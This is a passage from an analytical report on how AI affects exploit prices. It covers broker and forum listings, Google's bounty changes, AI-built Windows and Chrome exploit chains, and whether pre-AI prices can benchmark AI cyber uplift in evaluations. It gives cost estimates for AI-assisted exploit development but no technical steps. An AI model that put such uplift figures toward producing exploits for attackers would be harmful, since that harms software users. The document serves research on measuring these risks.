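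Bi.Zone's claim about AI may be true of the tools criminals have. Xiao and colleagues used Mythos Preview to produce eight Windows exploits, but Epoch AI describes Mythos Preview as an internal Anthropic model. Pedhapati used a public model for his Discord attack, but he spent 20 hours getting it unstuck, which a less skilled attacker might not have managed.

The move to private channels makes the steady prices harder to interpret, because forum prices cover only the sellers who stayed. If the best sellers left first, the remaining exploits are worse on average, and a steady price means that exploits of the same quality have become more expensive. Prices may also have fallen in private channels, where Bi.Zone can't easily see them. Its November analysis of zero-day advertisements found one that disappeared within a day and another that lasted less than six hours, according to CNews. The exploits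 may have sold quickly, or the sellers may have preferred to continue in private.

Bi.Zone's price ranges are also too wide to show a modest change. Exploits for known flaws in web applications cost $500 to $10,000, and zero-days for corporate equipment start at $50,000 and can exceed $100,000. EngineerIT's *Half of dark web exploit listings target zero-day vulnerabilities* (2024) provides the best earlier comparison, with averages from Kaspersky, another Russian security company. For 2023 and 2024, these were about $100,000 for remote code execution exploits and $60,000 for exploits that give an attacker more control once inside a system.

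Kaspersky's two average asking prices both fall within Bi.Zone's 2026 range of asking prices, so a tenfold drop is unlikely, but a drop of a third could easily go unnoticed. The averages come from just over 20 listings. Kaspersky also saw a Microsoft Outlook zero-day advertised for nearly $2 million, and including one such listing among 20 would raise the average by about $100,000.

AI should affect n-days sooner than zero-days, because attackers can use a patch to locate the flaw. TrendAI's *Old Vulnerabilities, New AI Era, Amplified Risk* covers the n-day trade from January 2023 to January 2026, so it describes the market before Mythos Preview. About 70 percent of the exploits buyers requested were for vulnerabilities more than two years old, and nearly 8 percent were for ones between 10 and 15 years old. Most buyers who named a price were willing to pay $5,000 or more. Old exploits still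 had many targets. In February 2026, TrendAI found more than 270,000 systems exposed to a Windows flaw from 2020.

TrendAI also compared asking prices for n-days on the forums with what its Zero Day Initiative pays for zero-days in the same products:

| Product | Forum price, n-day | Zero Day Initiative price, zero-day |
|---|---|---|
| VMware ESXi (runs virtual machines) | Over $1M | $100,000–150,000 |
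| Microsoft Office | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Firefox | $5,000–100,000 | $50,000–100,000 |
| Printers | $2,500 | $7,500–10,000 |

Difficulty can't explain the price in the top row, since a disclosed flaw is easier to exploit than one nobody has found. One ESXi server can run many of a company's machines, so a criminal who breaks into it reaches all of them. The forum figures need care because TrendAI gives a price range of $500 to $115,000 in its text but lists ESXi at over $1 million in its table. It also gives an average of roughly $100,000 for Microsoft exploits, but the example it cites is a forum post offering a Windows n-day for $10,000 and a Windows zero-day for $150,000.

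Even $10,000 is five times the roughly $2,000 in AI fees that Mythos Preview's Windows exploits cost. If models that capable reach criminals, n-day sellers will probably lose business first. Bi.Zone's steady price range of $500 to $10,000 for known web flaws suggests that this hadn't happened on a large scale by August.

### What people in the trade expect

Brokers' price lists give almost no evidence on this question. Crowdfense's last known list predates Mythos Preview, and no purchases have been documented under IRIS C2's July 2026 offer. An unchanged price on an outdated list isn't evidence that the price is stable, so the recent evidence on broker prices is mostly insiders' opinions.

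Ondrej Vlcek of AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, argues in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that cheap AI searches make the best exploits more valuable. Everyone queries the same few public models, he says, so everyone else can find whatever one user finds with a simple prompt. Buyers pay for exclusivity, and such a flaw loses it almost at once, so easy finds become worthless while an exploit that only one party can find becomes more valuable. As evidence he cites top offers of $1.5 million in 2016, $2.5 million in 2019 and $7 million to $9 million "today".

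The prices don't support this reasoning, though it is plausible. The first two match Zerodium's offers and the last matches Crowdfense's 2024 list, so the series ends too early to measure AI's effect on prices in 2026. Vlcek also writes that brokers "are paying" these sums, but they are maximum offers. His conclusion serves the commercial interest of AISLE, which sells the ability to find vulnerabilities that other tools miss.

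Claudia d'Antoine, who runs the security firm Margin Research, expects exploits to lose value faster. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) defines a half-day as a zero-day exploit for software that AI models scan so heavily that somebody else will probably find the same flaw soon. A half-day is worth as much as any other zero-day, but only for a short time. D'Antoine argues that many of the best offensive researchers now work for companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, where they train models on the most popular targets.

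AI has ruined at least one exploit early. In 2025 Google's AI system Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. According to *What Is a Bug Worth?*, Google's threat analysts had separately concluded that somebody was preparing to attack SQLite. Whoever had invested in that attack probably lost most of the money.

The effect of shorter exploit lifetimes on price depends on how long the buyer needs access. Suppose an exploit is worth $200,000 a month to a government. The government should pay at most $4 million for an exploit that lasts 20 months and at most $800,000 for one that lasts four. But if it needs access for the full 20 months, it will have to buy five of the short-lived exploits, which could cost the same $4 million in total. The price of an exploit would then have fallen by 80 percent, while a month of access would still cost $200,000. These numbers are illustrative,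 and d'Antoine gives no prices.

She also expects the market to swing quickly between too many half-days and too few, depending on the target, the time of year and which open AI models are leading. Testing this would require dated sales a few weeks apart, but hardly any dated sales are public, even ones years apart.

Vlcek and d'Antoine disagree partly about how often two AI systems find the same bug. If they often do, heavily scanned software will yield mostly half-days. Vlcek reports that when AISLE ran different analysis engines on identical code, their findings barely overlapped. If different systems rarely find the same bugs, a bug could stay secret for a long time even in software that everyone scans. The finding somewhat weakens his own claim that users of public models all draw on "one shared brain", though he could answer that complete engines differ more than simple prompts do.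 AISLE ran the comparison itself and has an interest in the result.

Casey Ellis, the Bugcrowd founder, predicts in *What Is a Bug Worth?* that the market will split. Governments will pay millions for a few full exploit chains, local police forces will buy cheap push-button tools for getting into phones, and the middle of the market will shrink. He thinks AI makes the cheap end cheaper but helps experts most at the expensive end. His evidence is a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which seven automated systems searched 54 million lines of code. They found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted, plus 18 real ones. Elite security teams built the top three systems.

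The contest is good evidence that experts build the best tools, but it isn't good evidence that novices gain less from using them. Ellis concedes that the middle of the market might not shrink if spyware vendors such as Intellexa survive. Bi.Zone's findings also count slightly against him, since prices held steady for zero-days in the middle of the market, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000.

### Bounties

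The best evidence on prices after April 2026 comes from bounty programmes, because software makers publish their rates and often explain changes. Google revised its Android and Chrome rewards in the spring and its Chrome rewards again in October.

| Google reward | Before | After | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel phone, zero-click chain that reaches the security chip and persists | $1M | $1.5M | Spring 2026 |
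| The same chain without persistence | $500,000 | $750,000 | Spring 2026 |
| Copying data out of the phone's secure hardware | $250,000 | $375,000 | Spring 2026 |
| Chrome, extra reward for running code in the part that displays pages | Paid | Ended | Spring 2026 |
| Chrome, basic reward for a memory flaw | $500 (implied) | $2,000 | October 2026 |

The Android figures come from HotHardware's *Google Raises Top Android Bug Bounty to $1.5 Million*, and Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million* (2026) explains why the Chrome extras ended. Google said it was prioritizing kinds of flaws that are "more challenging for automated AI tooling to find". No other buyer has come as close to saying that AI changed its prices. The changes fit a split market, with higher rewards for difficult phone exploit chains and lower ones for work that AI does well.

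But Google pays for different reasons than a broker does. It has its own AI tools, so it gains little from an outsider's report of a flaw those tools would find anyway, while a broker's customer might still pay well for the same flaw. All three Android rewards also rose by exactly 50 percent, which looks more like a single policy decision than three estimates of difficulty.

In October, by contrast, Google raised its rewards for Chrome flaws. Help Net Security's *Google quadruples Chrome bug bounty base pay* (2026) reports rewards of up to $20,000 for the most serious memory flaws and for some escapes from the browser's sandbox. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*, treats the rise as a retreat from earlier cuts. It came just after Xint's test had shown a sharp fall in the cost of finding a Chrome flaw.

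Google also applied the new rates to reports that had been in its queue since the end of April. Higher pay couldn't have attracted those reports, because researchers had already sent them. Google may have wanted to treat researchers fairly or keep them from leaving. It says the programme's main goal is to learn which flaws are severe and hard to uncover so that it can improve its own testing. That goal doesn't require Google to consider researchers' costs.

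Google paid $250,000 for XBOW's Chrome exploit chain, a price it had set in advance and that did not depend on how much the AI work cost. This was the standard maximum for a full Chrome chain under the spring rules, not counting a possible bonus for defeating a particular memory protection. *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit* (Cubbins, 2026) calls the reward a record, but the only source for that claim is one small outlet. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) reports that Google has since fixed all three bugs.

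### Programmes that stopped paying

Some software makers have cut off payments because of AI-written reports. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source programme, which covers software such as the programming language Go. Google blamed a surge in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", and promised an update in early 2027, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026).

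Daniel Stenberg, the founder of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended the project's bug bounty in January. He told Computer Weekly (*Vulnerability reports*, 2026) that more than 15 percent of submissions used to be real vulnerabilities, but that from 2025 the share was below 5 percent. His volunteers used to read, on average, fewer than seven reports to find one real flaw, and now read more than 20. If each report takes an hour at $200, the cost of finding a real flaw among the submissions has risen from about $1,300 to over $4,000, not counting any reward. Stenberg says each report also takes longer to check than it used to.

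Stenberg's and Google's decisions don't show that real flaws have become easy to find, because both had received too many invalid reports. A closed bounty looks like a price of zero, much like Zerodium's halt on Safari exploits in 2020, but Zerodium stopped buying because it had too many working exploits.

Intel has also suspended a bounty that paid up to $100,000 per flaw. Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program* (2026) says experts suspect AI-written reports are the reason, but Intel hasn't confirmed this.

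Apple has limited how many reports a researcher can have open at once, according to eSecurity Planet's *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*, whereas d'Antoine writes that it paused its bounty programme. Apple can suspend a researcher's open reports for 180 days after repeated unchecked AI submissions, and remove someone from the programme after more than two suspensions. MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026) reported in August that the top reward was still $2 million. It also notes that Apple's iOS 26.6 update fixed almost 90 vulnerabilities, some of which Apple credited to AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI. Apple is therefore getting both useful bugs and many worthless reports from AI.

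### Disclosures and attacks

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, covers January 2025 to August 2026. According to the summary in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), monthly disclosures more than doubled, from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers exploit 141 vulnerabilities in those eight months, compared with 127 in the whole of 2025. Zero-days among them rose from an average of 8 a month to 11.

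Subtracting the zero-days leaves the n-days, which rose from roughly 2.6 a month to 6.6. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to turn patches and disclosures into exploits. If so, more attackers can now make their own n-day exploits, and sellers should be losing customers. Steady forum prices would then mean either that new buyers have replaced the lost ones or that the attackers who make their own exploits never bought from forums.

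More disclosures could expose more of the bugs that secret exploits use, but doubling the disclosures doesn't necessarily double the risk to an exploit's holder. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck traced 1,061 vulnerabilities from the first half of 2026 to AI-assisted discovery and found confirmed attacks on only 14, or 1.3 percent. That was about the same rate as for other vulnerabilities, as CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* also reports. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI to find flaws in important software, produced more than 23,000 findings and 126 published entries, one of which has a confirmed attack.

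AI seems to be removing mostly bugs that nobody was exploiting, so it may shorten the life of secret exploits less than d'Antoine expects. The evidence is incomplete, though, because counts of exploited bugs miss the exploits that attackers hide best.

### Which predictions survive

| Prediction | Who makes it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Prices fall for every kind of exploit | The commentators Vlcek argues against | Google raised several rewards; forum prices held, on Bi.Zone's word |
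| Easy finds lose their value and scarce exploits gain | Vlcek | Google's spring changes fit; no broker prices from after April 2026 to test it |
| The market splits and the middle thins out | Ellis | Google's spring changes fit; mid-priced forum zero-days held steady |
| Exploits lose value quickly, with gluts and shortages | d'Antoine | The SQLite case fits; no dated sales to test it |
| Trade dries up because exploits don't last | The floor-and-ceiling model, if AI helps only defenders | Zero-day attacks rose; sellers were still advertising in October |

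The evidence rules out an across-the-board fall in prices and an end to all trade, at least up to the autumn of 2026. Prices for a single product could still have fallen a lot, and a phone chain could have halved in price since April without anyone outside the trade knowing. The evidence also can't distinguish Vlcek's prediction from Ellis's, since Vlcek and Ellis both expect cheap exploits to get cheaper and the best ones to hold their value.

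It may also be too early for prices to have reacted, since most of the price evidence is older than AI's ability to help produce exploits close to what brokers buy. Bi.Zone's findings on prices date from August, and the last detailed look at Crowdfense's list was in early 2026. XBOW's chain, the first AI-assisted exploit of that kind documented here, became public only in October.

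## Can market prices serve as the baseline for judging AI's effect on hacking?

Too few exploit sales have become public since April 2026 to show what AI has done to the market. Older prices may still be useful because buyers offered and paid them when people did nearly all the work. Someone measuring AI uplift could compare the cost of an AI-assisted exploit with those prices. The organisations that assess AI systems have so far built their baselines from other material.

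### How AI assessments set their baselines

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes tracking AI's effect on cyberattacks the way economists track inflation. Its "basket of cyber goods" holds seven common types of attack, from phishing to zero-days, each divided into stages such as reconnaissance, weaponization (preparing the tools for the attack) and delivery. To estimate a baseline cost for the stages, the researchers asked ten of Google's offensive security experts how much work a Google specialist of median skill, without AI tools, would need to repeat thirteen well-known attacks, including Stuxnet and the 2017 Equifax breach. They then converted the days of work into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year.

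Weaponization cost an average of $206,700 in the nine attacks where it was a bottleneck, or about five months of the specialist's time. This is close to the six months at the bottom of DeSombre Bernsen's range for a zero-day exploit, but the average also includes attacks that didn't need a zero-day. With so few attacks, a single case can change an average greatly. Without the SolarWinds spying campaign, the average cost of the last stage, what intruders do once they are inside, falls from $525,000 to $16,500.

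The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the difficulty of a hacking task by how many hours a human expert would need to complete it. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute timed experts on over a third of the tasks in its main cyber test suite and relied on their estimates for the rest. It then works out the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. By February 2026 that length was doubling every 4.7 months, and two later models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, beat that trend.

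AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the suite can barely measure its ability. Six months of work on a zero-day exploit is about 960 hours, 80 times as long as the longest task. AISI therefore has no human baseline for the kind of work that brokers pay for.

Of the published assessments, *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) came closest to using market prices. It collected 40 flaws in 25 real software systems, for which bug bounties had paid between $10 and $30,485, and scored AI systems partly by the bounties their work would have earned. The most successful system at finding flaws found five of the 40, with up to three attempts at each. The bounties for those five came to $3,720, and the AI bill for the whole test was about $123. Three other systems found two flaws each, worth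 between $1,025 and $2,400, so scoring by price separated systems that had found the same number. The more expensive flaws may have been harder to find, or they may have mattered more to the software's makers.

Zhang and colleagues gave no dollar value to their third kind of task, writing an exploit for a flaw the AI system already knows about. They note that the bounty totals leave out the harm attackers could do with the exploits. A broker's price would be the natural way to value this task, but brokers don't list prices for most of the software in the test.

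*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses another baseline, the yearly damage that attacks would do without AI. Its nine models of cyberattacks estimate this damage from threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. Experts then estimated how much AI would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage from each attack. In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time raised the total risk. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

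Other assessments compare a new model with older ones. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks to judge Mythos Preview and concluded that it was a major advance in exploit development. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) calls the same model a "step-change over previous frontier models". Such comparisons show that AI is improving, but a model ten times better than the last one could still cost more than a skilled person for the same job.

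AI companies also set safety thresholds in words. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, a model can reach the top cyber level by finding and exploiting zero-days in many "hardened" real-world systems without human help. The policy doesn't specify how many hours or dollars it takes to break a hardened system. An up-to-date iPhone and an up-to-date copy of Chrome would presumably both qualify, although Crowdfense offers nearly five times as much for an iPhone exploit.

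### Does anyone use broker prices?

No published AI assessment appears to take its baseline from what brokers offer or pay. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* comes nearest, using Crowdfense's 2024 offers as "one historical baseline" for how the trade worked before AI. But it declines to infer exploit prices from AI costs, arguing that, besides cost, a price depends on how useful, scarce and exclusive the exploit is, on legal risk, and on other ways the buyer could get the same result. The same objection applies to inferring costs from prices, which a baseline would require.

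Vlcek recommends broker prices to defenders as a way to estimate their losses. He reasons that a buyer who pays $9 million for an exploit expects to gain more than that from it. If he is right, the price mainly reflects what the buyer hopes to gain. His own examples show that this can be very different from how hard the hacking is. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the software that protects web traffic, was a simple mistake, and the flaw behind the 2023 MOVEit breaches was an ordinary one, but both did enormous damage because of the software they were in.

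Live in the Future has published this comparison, but it compared a phone exploit chain with a search of OpenBSD. A careful version has to start with similar products and then adjust both sides.

### Running the calculation once

Most published AI results can't be matched with a price on a broker's list. Brokers don't advertise prices for a way to crash OpenBSD or for a Firefox exploit that works only with some protections removed. The eight Windows exploits that Mythos Preview built came from patched flaws, while the listed prices are for zero-days. XBOW's Chrome chain on Windows is the best candidate for a comparison, because it used three new flaws and both Zerodium and Crowdfense listed a price for nearly the same thing.

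The baseline still has to be a price for the same kind of exploit. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* quotes a 2024 Crowdfense offer of up to $3 million for Chrome, twice the $1.5 million Crowdfense was offering for a desktop chain in early 2026. The larger offer is probably for a chain that also takes over a phone, like Crowdfense's $3.5 million offer for Safari. Using it as the baseline for a desktop chain would double the estimated saving from AI.

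Zerodium's last offer for a Chrome chain was $500,000, so offers range from $500,000 to $1.5 million. A second-hand estimate is that brokers pay 30 to 70 percent of their maximums, which would put the likely sale price between $150,000 and $1.05 million.

Next comes the step from price to production cost, and here there is hardly any evidence. The cost might equal the price if sellers compete hard, or be a fifth of it if a seller has no rivals, which gives $30,000 to $1.05 million for a chain built without AI. (Even the top figure isn't a firm limit, since researchers sometimes sell below cost.)

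The AI-assisted cost needs adjusting too. XBOW's AI bill was about $40,000. If one person supervised the work for six eight-hour days at $200 an hour, the total is about $50,000. If four people did, it is about $78,000. If only half of such campaigns succeed, the higher figure doubles to about $157,000 per success. Another month of one person's time to make the exploit reliable enough for a broker adds $32,000, for a total of about $190,000.

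| Stage | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker's offer | $500,000 | $1.5M | 3 |
| Likely sale price | $150,000 | $1.05M | 7 |
| Cost without AI | $30,000 | $1.05M | 35 |
| Cost with AI | $50,000 | $190,000 | 3.8 |
| Cost without AI ÷ cost with AI | 0.16 | 21 | About 130 |

The estimates range from AI making the Chrome chain about six times more expensive to making it 21 times cheaper. Without adjustments, Crowdfense's offer is 37.5 times XBOW's AI bill, which is outside that range.

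The extremes are unlikely because every error would have to point the same way. If the errors are independent and each quantity is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, the middle estimate is that AI made the chain 1.8 times cheaper. About nine in ten results fall between 1.8 times more expensive and six times cheaper. That range is still too wide to be much help, and the errors may not be independent, since a broker that pays well below its maximum may also leave sellers with thinner profits.

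A baseline of working hours gives a narrower range. Six to eighteen months of work on one exploit would cost $192,000 to $576,000, and AI's saving against that ranges from almost nothing to about a twelvefold cut. If a chain of three flaws took three times as long, it would cost up to $1.7 million by hand, and AI would cut the cost by a factor of three to 35.

Prices are a useful check on that last figure. If brokers do buy desktop Chrome chains for $1.5 million or less, few sellers can be spending $1.7 million to build one, so the interviewees' longest estimate, multiplied by three, is probably too high. This holds only if a seller has accepted those offers, and Crowdfense doesn't publish its purchases.

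The result also applies only to Chrome as it was in early 2026. Google keeps hardening the browser, so by 2028 the same kind of chain might take twice as much work without AI. Prices in 2028 won't reflect that extra work, because nearly every seller will presumably be using AI by then. Old prices can still serve as a baseline for old targets, but each year it will get harder to know what breaking a new target would cost without AI.

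### Agency records, open research and prices

Intelligence agencies and outside researchers also have evidence about how hard hacking is without AI.

| | Agency records | Open research | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The agency's own exploits, including its failures | Mostly shorter tasks and published successes | Best for phones and browsers; few actual sales |
| Delay | Years, if they come out at all | Weeks or months | Lists are immediate but can be out of date; sales take one to five years |
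| Checkability | None from outside | Good for public tests, poor for companies' own claims | Anyone can check an offer, but only courts and leaks confirm payments |
| Main bias | Unusually strict standards for stealth and reliability | Failed campaigns rarely appear | Advertising and demand |

Agencies have the best records of production cost, but only for their own work. Even as buyers, they see little of the market. DeSombre Bernsen writes that the supply chain is opaque to governments and to the firms in it, and that a government can almost never be sure an exploit it holds is unique. Because American agencies have strict standards, their costs would also overstate what a less careful attacker has to spend.

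Open research is the easiest to check and the quickest to correct. In November 2025, AISI put the doubling time of its task lengths at eight months, and three months later it cut the estimate almost in half. Researchers can also sometimes see hardening work without looking at prices. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* describes how Firefox's engineers read the logs of an AI search for flaws and found the model repeatedly trying an escape route that an earlier design change had closed. But hardly anybody publishes work on full zero-click phone chains, so open research covers them poorly.

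Delay matters less for prices than it appears from the table, because a baseline describes the past. Peter Williams made his first sale in 2022, and the public learned of it about three years later. That would be far too late for tracking AI's progress month by month, but the price is still just as useful as evidence about 2022. The larger problem is that nobody outside the case knows what he sold.

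### Are prices independent of the agencies?

Governments are the main buyers of exploits and hold the records of what they paid. A sceptic could say that public price data are therefore only a late and incomplete version of those records. If so, they can't replace the records or be used to check them.

Sellers know too, not just the agencies, and they often know more about difficulty than buyers do. Charlie Miller knew that finding his Linux bug had taken him one evening, but the government organisation that paid him $50,000 had only the price and the exploit. Sellers also know about their failed searches, most of which buyers never hear about. Leaks have produced further evidence that no government chose to release, such as emails showing what Hacking Team paid.

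Court records are less independent than leaks. In the Williams case, prosecutors decided which facts to make public and left out the products the exploits targeted. The public record is also a poor sample of the trade, since it mostly covers thieves who were caught and companies whose security failed.

D'Antoine points out that many of the people who know how hard hacking was before AI now work for AI companies. These companies could ask their staff how long past exploits took, much as Google DeepMind asked its experts. But old contracts may stop the staff from answering, and the companies have a commercial interest in the result.

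Consulting other people who know the prices answers only part of the objection, because agencies also influence prices. Suppose a large agency develops its own AI system and buys half as many exploits as before. Prices fall, and outsiders conclude that exploits have become cheap for everyone, when the fall only reflects one agency buying less. To avoid this mistake, they would need to know how many exploits the agency bought before and after the change, which they can't work out from prices.

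### What would improve the measure

The most direct improvement would be for governments to publish anonymised statistics on their exploit purchases, including the number of purchases and the median price for each type of product, such as a zero-click phone chain or a desktop browser chain. Totals alone aren't enough. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* reports that Google paid researchers more than $17 million in bounties in 2025, over 40 percent more than the year before, but this doesn't show whether the price of any particular flaw went up.

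An agency that buys only two phone exploit chains a year could reveal the details of a deal by publishing a median price, so several agencies would have to pool several years of data. The government-sponsored broker that DeSombre Bernsen proposes could do this conveniently, since many purchases would go through one office. In the Chrome case, reliable sale prices would remove the uncertainty about both the offer and the discount, shrinking the gap between the highest and lowest results from 130-fold to about 19-fold.

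Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to curb the misuse of commercial hacking tools. Participating governments have since agreed a voluntary code of practice, and they could also publish the value, length and number of targets of each spyware contract. That would help people who study abuse, but it would be of little use as a baseline for judging AI's effect on hacking, because vendors spread the cost of an exploit over many customers.

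Governments would get a more useful baseline than market prices if they awarded contracts only to vendors that report their yearly research spending and the number of infection methods that worked. But the vendors with the most to hide would be the least likely to bid, and governments may be reluctant because published figures would help rivals outbid them. DeSombre Bernsen wants the United States to use the Pall Mall Process to counter China's growing power in cyberspace, and that aim doesn't encourage openness about purchases.

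A standing public reward could measure the difficulty of hacking without help from governments. The sponsor would use Schechter's old idea of raising a reward until somebody claims it. It would name an exact target, such as the current version of Chrome on a fully updated Windows computer, and publish every claim. Suppose the reward starts at $50,000 and rises by $25,000 a month. Somebody claims it after six months at $200,000, Google fixes the flaws, and the reward restarts at $50,000. If the next claim comes after three months at $125,000, the cost of breaking Chrome has probably fallen, although more people may just be competing.

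Google already pays up to $250,000 for such a chain, so researchers would take their work there first unless Google ran the scheme itself. For an iPhone, a reward far below brokers' offers might attract nobody, however easy the phone had become to hack. A rising reward also wouldn't show what the work would cost without AI, because few people would compete without using it. Sponsors could ask winners to report their hours and AI bills, but the reward would mainly track changes after its launch.

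Only people who built exploits before AI became useful can supply the missing baseline, so a survey of sellers is more urgent than the other proposals. DeSombre Bernsen's interviews were mainly about how governments buy exploits. The survey would instead ask each seller about particular past sales, including the hours spent, the searches that failed, the price, any commission and whether the sale was exclusive. Fifty sellers describing three sales each would provide 150 records, far more than courts and leaks have produced in twenty years.

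Rodriguez and colleagues have worked out much of the method. They asked for ranges instead of single numbers, had the experts rate their own confidence, and had a second expert review each estimate. Their experts were guessing what other people's attacks would have taken, while sellers would be describing their own work. Sellers might exaggerate their effort to justify high prices, and some have signed contracts that forbid them to discuss a sale. A university could collect the answers anonymously and publish only averages. It might also ask about hours but not prices, since hours are more useful and sellers may be more willing to share them.

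With good data on both prices and hours, the remaining uncertainty in the Chrome case would be the 3.8-fold range on the AI side, which AI companies could narrow themselves. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* lists what they should publish after each campaign, including the number of runs, the cost of failed runs, the hours people spent checking results and the effort of building the system around the model. It estimates that checking the 112 Firefox reports from Opus 4.6 could have cost anywhere from $5,600 to $56,000. Anthropic could replace that tenfold range with a single number if it recorded the hours.
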